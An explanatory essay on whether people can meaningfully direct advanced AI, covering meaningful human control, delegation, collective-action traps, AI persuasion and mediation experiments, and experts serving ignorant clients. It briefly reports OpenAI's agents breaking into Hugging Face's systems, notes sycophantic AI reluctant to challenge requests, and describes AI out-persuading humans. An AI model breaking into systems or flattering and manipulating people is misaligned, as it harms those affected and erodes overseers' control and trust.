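# Whether humans can direct advanced AI to solve problems they cannot solve themselves

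## What directing an AI involves

Directing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding what it works on and what counts as success, so that if people wanted something different, the system would produce different results. Programmers direct ordinary software by writing out every step. People direct current AI systems mostly by describing a goal in everyday language and leaving the steps to the system. This works well enough while users can judge the results. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied part of the question of whether it still works when the system solves problems that its users could not solve and might not recognise as solved.

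A health minister with no training in biology might ask an AI system for a cure for a disease. Even if the system can design a molecule that would work, much else determines what she can do with it. She has to want this cure enough to spend money and staff on it rather than on something else. She has to say which patients it is for, and what side effects and costs she would accept. Someone has to check whether the proposed cure works or only appears to. Then a factory has to make it, a regulator has to approve it and doctors have to prescribe it.

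Parts of the case are already close to practice. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports OpenAI's claim that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed by its model GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on OpenAI's own test of 99 drug-chemistry questions, compared with 58.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results come from the company that sells the models, and a protein that binds in a laboratory is a long way from a medicine. Even if both results are accurate, they concern the design of the molecule and leave the minister's budget, her instructions and her regulator unchanged.

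Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *The Steering Problem* framed this gap as the question of whether anyone given human-level cognitive abilities as a black box could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. He noted that researchers can define good prediction or good planning, but nobody can say exactly what it means to be as useful as possible. His example was an AI system that runs an academic conference. A full list of what makes a conference good would be very long, if anyone could write it. A system that imitates successful organisers will do no better than they do. A system that maximises participants' reported satisfaction will deliver whatever the survey measures, and a thorough survey is expensive.

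Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and he counts its benefits as available once some people could obtain them if they chose. People who could have used such a system to cure cancer but never did would still have had access to the benefits under his definition. The definition suits his purpose of specifying when researchers have solved a technical problem, but the minister's patients would benefit only if someone chose to use the system.

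### When direction is meaningful

An instruction is little evidence that a person is directing an AI, because even a minister who signs whatever plan the system produces has given one. Her direction is meaningful if the result would have been different had she wanted something else, and if she can notice when the work has failed and revise or stop it.

The tests draw heavily on a debate about weapons. In the 2010s campaigners and governments demanded that autonomous weapons stay under "meaningful human control", without a detailed theory of what the phrase required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. One, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. "Respond" here means that if the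 reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed accordingly, an idea taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system can therefore have a good record and still fail the tracking condition. The paper describes an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

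The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may hold them accountable for those effects. Being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls almost nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody in this case satisfies the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse.

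The test of different wishes corresponds to the part of tracking that concerns reasons. To notice failure, a person needs the understanding that tracing requires and enough evidence about the world to apply it. The 2018 account has no separate condition for revising and stopping, although tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on revision. In its example, an AI agent manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a sound local reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away students, whom she is committed to supervising, because they tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved each refusal and still rejected the pattern. Watching every action would defeat the point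 of delegating, so Baum and colleagues have her exercise control before and after the work. Beforehand, she writes down the purposes, the limits, the considerations that should count and when the agent must hand back to her. Afterwards, she inspects the record and revises what she wrote. Baum and colleagues think a complete statement at the outset is impossible, so the scheme depends on her ability to see from the record what she forgot to say. A professor reading her own diary can do this more easily than a minister reading about molecules, because she knows the subject.

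The 2018 account is more lenient than the three tests in one respect, because the reasons and the understanding can be those of any suitable human along the chain, including designers and legislators. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the company that built it directs it and the minister does not. Control also does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack with a weapon that suits his purpose satisfies both conditions, and a minister can likewise direct an AI system towards a foolish end.

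Direction also comes in degrees. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts tracking and tracing to research and argues that scientists' control grows as the two conditions hold more fully. The standards come from the discipline. Biologists, for example, control a routine method for copying DNA when they can show that each step meets the field's benchmarks and explain how the outcome came about. The minister cannot do this herself, but she can employ people who can. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), on AI-assisted research in ethics, applies a stricter test, which is whether the person directing the AI understood the output and endorses it as their own intellectual contribution. That is a reasonable demand on an author, but the minister doesn't need to be the author of the cure, as long as she would find out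 if it failed.

### The vocabulary of delegation

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In their theory, the agent knows things the principal does not, so a minister can keep the formal authority to decide while real authority passes to whoever holds the knowledge. The theory usually also assumes that the agent has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives. Baum and colleagues use the same terms for AI but drop the assumption about interests, because an AI agent may have acquired dispositions that depart from its instructions without pursuing a rival interest. Congruence is the probability that the agent would choose what the principal would have chosen if informed.

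A specification states what the principal wants, in words, in code or as a formal theorem. Verification means establishing that a proposed answer is correct, as opposed to finding it. Understanding also requires knowing why the answer is correct, well enough to explain, adapt and extend it. People can verify an answer without understanding it. For example, a clinical trial can verify that a drug works while its mechanism remains unclear.

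Formal proof in mathematics offers the cleanest separation between checking an argument and understanding it. Mathematicians or AI systems write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. A reader who cannot follow the argument can still rely on the check, provided that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people had in mind. This condition matters for the machine proofs of 2026. Few problems outside mathematics can be checked so strictly. For the rest, researchers work on scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems outperform them, for instance by having a second system search for errors. Scalable oversight is a branch of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

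### Capability and willingness in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders have to take that estimate largely on trust because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment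 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The argument that follows assumes a willing AI, one that tries to do what its user asks. "Tries" here describes behaviour, and means that the system applies its full capability to the task as the user intended it. The well-motivated human in Christiano's question has the same role, and Carlsmith means something similar by eliciting what an AI system can do. The assumption is generous, given that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Making it anyway helps identify the difficulties that would remain if nobody had to worry about such behaviour.

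### Five conditions for a useful result

Five conditions must hold for the minister's request to lead to a treatment that helps patients. The probabilities below are invented to show how these conditions combine.

| Condition | In the minister's case | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | She prefers this cure to other uses of the money and staff | 0.6 |
| Stated | Her request captures what she would want on reflection | 0.7 |
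| Solved | The system finds a treatment that meets the request | 0.3 |
| Checked | Somebody establishes that the treatment works | 0.6 |
| Used | Factories, regulators and doctors bring it to patients | 0.5 |

If the conditions are independent, the chance of a useful result is their product:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

If the minister had a system that always found a treatment, "solved" would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the product would rise to about 13%. That is the product of the other four numbers, so better problem-solving alone can't raise it further. No other single improvement would have gained as much, because "solved" was the lowest of the five numbers. The largest remaining gain would come from raising "used" from 0.5 to 1, which would double the product to about 25%.

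The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the conditions are independent. The product is exact without that assumption if each probability is conditional on the conditions above it in the table, but changing one number may then change the others. A capable AI system may well raise the other probabilities as well as "solved". It could interview the minister about what she would accept, draft a precise request, propose a trial that would expose a failure, and explain the evidence to her in terms she understands. If such help raised "stated" and "checked" to 0.9 each, with "solved" at 1, the chance of a useful result would be about 24% instead of 13%.

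It is uncertain how far current systems can give that help, and the evidence for progress is strongest where a program can score the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results bear on the minister's hope that AI will do her checking for her, because designing an evaluation means building a check, and scoring an argument means checking without an answer key. The results are for models from one autumn, and scores in this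 field have moved quickly.

The value for "solved" also varies by type of task. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at monitoring training runs in 79% of cases and at writing the code that serves models to users in 25%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI does in practice because their designers favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. If he is right, a minister who takes her value for "solved" from a benchmark will set it too high.

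The model is also crude in counting a false cure that passes the check as worth zero, when it could do serious harm, and in allowing only one attempt. Three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, but the minister gains from this only if somebody can identify the one that worked.

Even flawless help with finding, stating and checking would leave her at 30%, the product of "wanted" and "used". AI might raise those two factors as well, by making the cure cheaper or easier to manufacture. It might also persuade her to want the cure, but then it would be doubtful whether her wish was directing the work. Carlsmith notes that some benefits must wait for real-world experiments and new infrastructure, however good the thinking behind them, and that regulation can stop AI systems from building houses just as it stops people.

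## Problems held up by will or institutions

Many of the problems that people hope advanced AI will solve already have remedies. Engineers know how to generate electricity without burning coal and how to bring clean water to a city, yet coal plants keep running and many cities still lack safe water. Another remedy will help only if people are more willing to adopt it than the existing ones.

*Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Friedman, 2026) makes this case through an invented conversation. Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, wrote the opinion essay for Project Syndicate. In it, people complete a superintelligence in 2035, after spending $15 trillion, and ask it how humanity can live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonise the economy, which takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and adds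 that they have had this plan since the early 2020s. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem", which technology companies mistake for an information problem. He thinks the race to build superintelligence also worsens climate change, because data centres accounted for a fifth of recent growth in electricity demand.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that problems of this kind last because solving them takes coordination on a huge scale among parties who habitually follow their own short-term interests. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to end poverty or global warming must therefore believe that humans have overlooked a solution that works, that everyone can morally accept, and that people can carry out with the time and resources they have. The chapter grants that a cheap and easy answer to climate change may exist,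 but says there is a significant chance that no AI will deliver one. It also doubts that anyone will soon build a superintelligence, relying on criticisms of AI systems published by 2024, some of which no longer hold for later systems. The point about coordination doesn't depend on those criticisms, since it applies to any system that has to work through existing governments, however capable it is.

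### Knowledge, will and institutions

A problem can persist because nobody knows how to solve it, because too few people want it solved, or because no institution can carry out the solution. These cases differ in what would happen if people received a complete and correct plan for free. If they would then solve the problem, they lack knowledge. If they would decline to pay to carry it out, they lack will. If they would pay but no government or company has the authority or the staff to do the work, they lack an institution.

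Predicting the shapes of proteins was a problem of knowledge. Biologists wanted the answer, laboratories were ready to use it, and nobody had to raise a tax before researchers could benefit. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama credits AlphaFold, an AI system built under Demis Hassabis, with solving protein-folding problems that had seemed beyond earlier technology.

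The main obstacle to an American carbon tax is a lack of political will. Friedman points out that Singapore already has one, so other governments have a model to copy. He recommends that the United States tax carbon broadly and return the money as clean-energy dividends, though he expects the country's "calcified" politics to make that difficult. A superintelligent AI might improve the tax rate and the dividends, but American legislators would still have to vote for them.

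Fukuyama's own example concerns institutions. An engineer from a leading AI company suggested in a presentation that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners object to torn-up streets. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" buy cheap water and resell it at extortionate prices.

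Fukuyama's list of obstacles in an unnamed city includes both a lack of will and a lack of means. Residents who refuse to pay more lack the will, whereas a finance minister who can't raise taxes and a state that can't disarm a gang lack the means. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them. But he also writes that what's missing is an implementation plan for the particular city, and a capable AI might be good at writing one. It could work out charges that spare the poorest households, a pension offer that the union would accept, and a construction schedule that keeps the shops open. Some of the apparent lack of will may come from not knowing which bargain people would accept. The gangs are harder to deal with, because any plan would need a police force that will carry it out.

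### Why nobody acts alone

People can lack the will to solve a problem even when they all understand it and would gain from solving it. Suppose ten states each decide whether to act against a shared problem. A state that acts gives up 10 units, and its action brings 2 units to every state, including itself. If all ten act, each gives up 10 and receives 20, for a net gain of 10. A state that acts alone gives up 10 and receives 2, for a net loss of 8.

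That loss is the same whatever the other states do. If five others act, a state that stays out collects 10 and pays nothing, while a state that joins them collects 12 and pays 10, which leaves it with 2, again 8 less. Each state therefore stays out, and all ten end up with nothing when each could have had 10. Better information would not help, since they already know every number in the example.

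More generally, let *n* be the number of states, *b* the benefit of one act to each state, and *c* the cost of acting. States face this trap whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, which in this example means any cost between 2 and 20. Above 20, the remedy isn't worth the cost even if every state acts, and below 2, each state acts out of self-interest.

| Cost of acting | Gain to a state that acts alone | Gain to each state if all act | Smallest pact worth joining |
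|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8 | 10 | 6 states |
| 5 | −3 | 15 | 3 states |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 18.5 | none needed |

Halving the cost from 10 to 5 is a large technical achievement, but still no state acts alone. Cutting it to 1.5 leads all ten to act without a treaty or persuasion. If states can make binding agreements, halving the cost makes a pact easier to form, as the last column shows. A pact is worth joining when its members would gain even if nobody outside it acted. At a cost of 10 that takes six members, who each receive 12, and at a cost of 5 it takes only three. Three governments can reach agreement more easily than six, although the other seven states then benefit without paying.

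States could also escape the trap by fining any member that fails to act. If acting costs 10, a fine of more than 8 would be enough, but some body would have to be able to collect it, so the difficulty would move from will to institutions.

The example contains the best answer to Friedman, which is that an AI system would turn a problem of will into one of engineering if it pushed the cost of a remedy below what each party gains from its own action. Friedman rejects this possibility for climate change, even if superintelligence were to deliver nuclear fusion, because he argues that warming reinforces itself once the world passes certain tipping points. His argument is that fusion would arrive too late, which gives no reason to think that states would refuse a source of energy cheaper than coal.

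Solar power has already provided a rough test of this answer. The investment bank Lazard, which publishes yearly estimates of electricity costs, estimated that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 89% between 2009 and 2019. In the example, a fall of that size would take the cost from 10 to 1.1, well below the threshold. Countries responded out of self-interest. Friedman reports that China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined, and few people would attribute that mainly to concern for the rest of the world.

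The trial also showed the limits of cheap solar panels. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2019 than in 2009, because cheap panels do not close existing power stations or make steel. Electricity from remote deserts also needs lines to carry it. China has built the world's largest network of ultra-high-voltage lines to bring power from its western provinces to its coast. In the United States, price is now less of an obstacle to solar power, but the country still has to build a grid, and Friedman fears that politics will hold up an overhaul comparable to China's.

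Governments, including Germany's, subsidised solar power while it was expensive, and manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply by making a great many of them. Some political will therefore came before the low price. An AI system that could design a cheap panel without those years of production would reduce the political will needed early on, but nobody has shown how much of the learning it could skip.

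Solar power was also a favourable case, because a panel produces electricity that its owner can use or sell. Removing carbon dioxide from the air produces little that anyone would buy for its own sake, so its cost would have to fall much further before states paid for it out of self-interest. When the solution is restraint, such as catching fewer fish, most of the cost is income that people give up, which better technology reduces only indirectly.

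### How much more intelligence would help

Fukuyama extends his doubts about water systems to economic growth in general. Some people in the AI industry expect superintelligence to raise growth in advanced economies from 2 or 3% a year to 10, 15 or even 20%. He replies that intelligence isn't the binding constraint, the factor that limits growth even if the others improve. Humanity already has more cognitive ability than ever before. Growth depends on making physical objects, which he thinks is limited in several ways. The planet lacks the resources to give eight billion people an American standard of living. Designers have to build a product, watch it fail and change it, because no machine can simulate material objects well enough to replace this process. Politics then slows down the products that survive testing. He thinks Silicon Valley overlooks these limits because it made its money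 in software, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

His claim about simulation is too strong. AlphaFold, which he praises, predicts some protein structures well enough to save biologists many experiments. A more defensible claim is that simulation reduces the number of experiments needed but does not eliminate them. His argument about resources also assumes that growth will use materials at roughly today's rate, which better engineering could change.

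Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up the same question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do about labour or land, and listed five things that limit them. The outside world moves at its own speed, and greater intelligence does not by itself make cells grow faster. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

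Amodei's list covers much of what Fukuyama says about experiments and politics, but the two differ over how these limits change with time. Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of them later, for example by designing experiments that need less time. On that basis he thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He was less confident about economic development in poor countries, where human constraints matter more, and his view there is close to Fukuyama's view of the water system.

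By September 2026 Amodei was calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier". Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, summarise his aim as avoiding catastrophe while still developing an AI that eliminates disease and solves the climate crisis. They are critics of his position, and regard the reckless expansion of computing as a bigger threat than any AI apocalypse. If their summary is fair, Amodei still has the same hopes for what AI could do but now wants companies to develop it more slowly. Slowing down is itself a collective-action problem, because a company that does so alone loses ground to its rivals.

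Faster progress could also make institutions a tighter constraint than they are now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that rapid advances would raise new questions, such as what rights digital beings should have and who owns resources in space, far faster than human institutions can handle. Forethought thinks an aligned superintelligence could solve some of these challenges but not all. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law can cope with one invention that calls for legislation, but if ten arrive together, it either passes worse laws or falls behind, even if each invention is an improvement.

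### Problems the operators never raise

Climate change and unsafe water at least have campaigners. Over a longer period, it also matters what a willing AI does about problems its operators ignore. The health minister's system will work on the diseases she asks about. If she never thinks about a parasite that affects a few poor villages, the system may have the knowledge to treat it but no instruction to do so.

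Alignment researchers have argued over a more abstract case they call metaphilosophy, the study of how people should answer philosophical questions and how they could tell a sound answer from a persuasive mistake. The subject becomes practical if a government or company gains control of a very powerful AI, because whoever controls it would then face choices that there is no agreed method for making, such as how to weigh the interests of distant generations.

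If the operators see that a problem is hard and want it solved, a deferential AI seems good enough. It can raise arguments they had not considered and take on other work so that they have more time to think. It can also ask for approval before doing anything drastic and let them extend its freedom gradually as they make up their minds. The outlook is much worse if the operators don't care. A deferential system then has no reason to pursue the problem, and the operators would have little reason to use a system that pursued it against their wishes. On this view, the solution has to come from changing people's minds rather than from better AI design.

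A system that serves only its operators' current wishes does not correct their blind spots. One that serves what they would want after learning more may tell the minister about the parasite once and then respect her answer, as a good human adviser might. This second kind of system also carries a risk, because it has to judge what she would think on reflection, and she can't easily check that judgement.

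This argument also leaves out some influence that designers of AI systems have. A few companies decide how their systems behave by default, and it may be easier to convince those companies to build in help with moral questions than to convince every user to ask for it. Many users who would never request such help might accept it if offered. Competition limits how far a company can go, since users who find the questions tiresome can switch to a rival.

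Some people would leave these problems until later because they expect society to coordinate when the need becomes clear. The same reasoning would have excused everyone from working on AI alignment, since society could supposedly have agreed to delay advanced AI until it was safe, but few alignment researchers would rely on such an agreement. Timing is also a problem if AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up moral thinking. Operators who eventually start to care may find that new technologies have already changed what they value, or that their system is better at engineering than at philosophy.

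In one thought experiment, the people who control a superintelligence can choose ten billion years of splendid life on Earth for nearly everyone, on condition that humanity never uses anything beyond the solar system. Most people would probably accept at once. Someone who believes that more good lives are always better, and that other star systems could support vastly more of them, would consider the deal disastrous. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not help settle their disagreement.

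The conclusion that acceptance would be a disaster depends on a contested view in population ethics, the study of how to value the number of people who exist, so the case is weak evidence that ordinary wishes would waste the future. It does support the narrower claim that controllers who act on their first wish may close off options they would later have preferred, and an obedient AI makes it easier to act on a first wish. Delaying irreversible choices would help keep those options open whichever view of population ethics is right, but the controllers would have to want the delay and the institutions that govern them would have to tolerate it.

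### AI that supplies the will

If a problem persists because too few people want to solve it, AI might help by persuading more of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human who argued for the position, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

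One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, were paid to do research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI's lead was 5.6 points over ordinary people who had done best in a persuasion tournament, and 8.2 points over people recruited at random. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

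Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their results didn't improve significantly. Restricting the AI worked better. In the first experiment it had written 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap between it and the coached debaters disappeared.

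In the last experiment, participants could give real money to the charity Save the Children. AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. Donating is closer to the will that is missing on public problems, because the participants gave up something of their own for strangers. But one donation to a well-known charity is a much smaller commitment than paying higher energy bills for years. The main opinion results come from ratings people gave immediately after the conversation, and all the conversations were in text, where an AI's speed gives it the greatest advantage.

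Persuasion would not change the ten states' payoffs, but it could change how much each state cares about the others. One act brings 2 to the state that acts and a total of 18 to the other nine. If a state values a gain to others at a fraction *w* of the same gain to itself, it will act when 2 + 18*w* is greater than the cost. At a cost of 10, *w* has to be above 0.44, which is very generous for a government. At a cost of 5, it only has to be above 0.17. Halving the cost did not lead any selfish state to act, but it could work when combined with modest persuasion. The experiments do not measure *w*, and persuading a state's citizens is only part of persuading its government.

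Opponents of a climate policy, such as coal companies, can use the same persuasive AI as its supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the side with the most capable AI could come to win contests over legislation and elections, even when its rival has the stronger case. The net effect on political will is uncertain if both sides have equal access, and depends on the user's aims if only one side has it.

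AI systems can also help people reach agreement without arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one language model drafts statements that a group might share, and another predicts how far the members would endorse each draft. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

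*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the same experiments and reports that groups were less divided after the process than before. Statements written after a round of criticism won more approval than the earlier ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the population of the United Kingdom, groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. The preference for the machine's statements was fairly narrow, and Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed, fairness and usability with many people than on its being better than a human.

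Public problems are difficult because people can approve a statement without giving anything up. A group may agree that the city should have clean water, then disagree again when they have to pay for it. Participating also takes time, which AI hardly reduces. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI systems can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

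### Whether persuaded people are still directing

Other people influence what everyone wants, so a person can direct an AI towards a goal that somebody talked her into. The AI in the persuasion experiments fails the test of different wishes, however, because it argued for a fixed position and would have done so even if the participant had wanted the opposite. Whoever chose the position, rather than the participant, was directing the AI.

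Some of these changes of mind may still be legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied, and people who learn relevant facts often have good reason to reconsider. The AI's lead was also smaller with participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, as one would expect if it persuaded people partly by teaching them. But six replies of 294 words come to more than 1,700 words in a conversation of about 15 minutes, and few people could check the claims in them as they arrived. An AI can persuade people by informing them, by giving them more than they can examine, or by doing both, and the total shift in opinion doesn't separate these effects.

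The Habermas Machine does better on the test of different wishes. Its statements depend on what the participants write, so a group with other opinions would get a different statement, and participants can reject a draft and say why. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, it also weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. The objections concern the goal its designers gave it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not propose consensus as the goal around which people should organise discussion. A person may endorse a statement because it captures her view or because it is vague enough to offend nobody, and a model that predicts endorsement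 favours both kinds of statement.

Suppose the health minister has her cure, but too few voters want to pay for it. She could instruct an AI to talk to each voter until enough agree. She would be directing the AI, but the better it worked, the less say voters would have over the result. She could instead give them a system that presents the case on both sides, discloses who commissioned it, and leaves them time to check its claims before a vote she has promised to respect. Fewer voters might agree to pay for the cure, but they would be making the decision themselves.

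## Delegating to an agent that knows more

Suppose the health minister wants the cure, has the money, and has persuaded the voters, but knows no biology and is about to hand the work to an AI that knows a great deal. In his 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the main limit in such cases is usually the client's ignorance, and that a better expert does little to overcome it. He was writing about alignment research, but the argument applies to any thinking that people delegate because they can't do it themselves.

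### The ignorant client

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. The minister could unknowingly make the same kind of request by asking for a blood test that catches every early cancer and never alarms a healthy person. If some healthy people have more of the measured protein in their blood than some cancer patients do, no cut-off can achieve both. A well-meaning expert might ignore the impossible part and deliver something sensible, but he would be guessing what she wants and could guess wrong.

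A client can also misread what the expert tells her. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a text-prediction model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that it isn't a forecast. Wentworth expected at least 30% of people who hope to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, and thought that real ones would be subtler. The example is dated, since companies now train their models to answer questions as well as to continue a text. But the minister could still read "well tolerated" as "safe", when a pharmacologist means only that most patients could put up with the side effects.

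Choosing an expert also takes expertise. Wentworth cites the essayist Paul Graham's remark that people without taste can't recognise a good designer from his portfolio, and can't rely on his awards because those follow fashion. With AI, people choose which behaviour to train or prompt for. If the people who rate a model's answers can't tell expert work from a confident imitation, their ratings will reward both.

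Finally, the client may not notice that she has failed. People normally cope with ignorance by trial and error, which only works if someone notices the errors. A minister will hear about it if her new drug kills patients within a week, but she may never find out if it takes a few months off the lives of people who were already very ill. The argument depends most on this point, because a client who notices bad results can eventually correct a confused request or replace a bad expert.

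Wentworth accepts that better interfaces would help. He retells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs the equivalent for the minister has to know which mistakes she is likely to make, and that again requires knowing the subject. He therefore mainly advises clients to learn more about the subject themselves. He expects even partial knowledge to help, so the minister could benefit from a few weeks of briefings.

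A reviewer, in comments published with the essay, objects that it overlooks the main reason for hope, that people can judge an idea more easily than they can invent it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution, and open debate would be useless. This is a good reply when the judges are experts, but a weaker one for the minister, because biologists can have a productive debate that she cannot follow.

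Developers could also train an AI to explain its answers in whatever way helps the listener most, and to ask questions before it starts. This would work well for impossible requests. If the AI told the minister that no blood test can do everything she asked for, she could choose between missing some cancers and alarming some healthy people. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI systems with a tendency to please may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, whoever makes it, unlike the expert in the sketch, who objected.

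The reviewer also worries that trainers can test explanations on questions whose answers they know, but have no comparable test for the questions they actually want to ask. Another worry is that an overconfident company might consult its own AI, receive an overconfident plan, and carry it out. The reviewer still thinks outsourcing could achieve something if people took one step at a time, reflected on each proposal for a long time, and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A willing AI would make those safeguards unnecessary, but people would still need time and caution.

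### Why laypeople can use doctors

Ordinary life provides a lot of evidence against Wentworth. People who can't read a scan benefit from surgery, and people who know no mechanics drive over bridges. This works largely because they don't have to judge the surgeon or the engineer themselves.

A patient with a licensed doctor knows that medical experts have examined the doctor. Regulators similarly check AI tools that have a single job, such as finding tumours in scans, by comparing their answers with known diagnoses. A general system that proposes new treatments has no equivalent licence, and passing the doctors' examination would not be an adequate substitute. Examiners ask a sample of questions and infer that a candidate who answers them can handle the rest of the job. Long experience with human candidates supports that inference, but AI systems have often done very well in examinations and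 still made mistakes that no doctor would make.

Reputation works when somebody eventually sees the results. Millions of people may use the same AI model, so a fault that would take decades to show up among one surgeon's patients could show up in days. But companies replace their models within months, so much of a model's reputation comes from its predecessors. It also comes mostly from tasks whose results users could judge, and a good record on those tasks is weaker evidence about the model's work on a new kind of drug.

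The law adds duties of care and loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency to AI, citing legal scholars who say that in exchange for a specialist's service, a client becomes vulnerable to an agent whose use of discretion she can't easily observe. A doctor who abuses that position can lose money and a career, but an AI system has neither, so a court would have to hold its developer or user liable. Courts also tend to ask what a competent practitioner would have done, which is hard to answer about a treatment that no practitioner could have designed.

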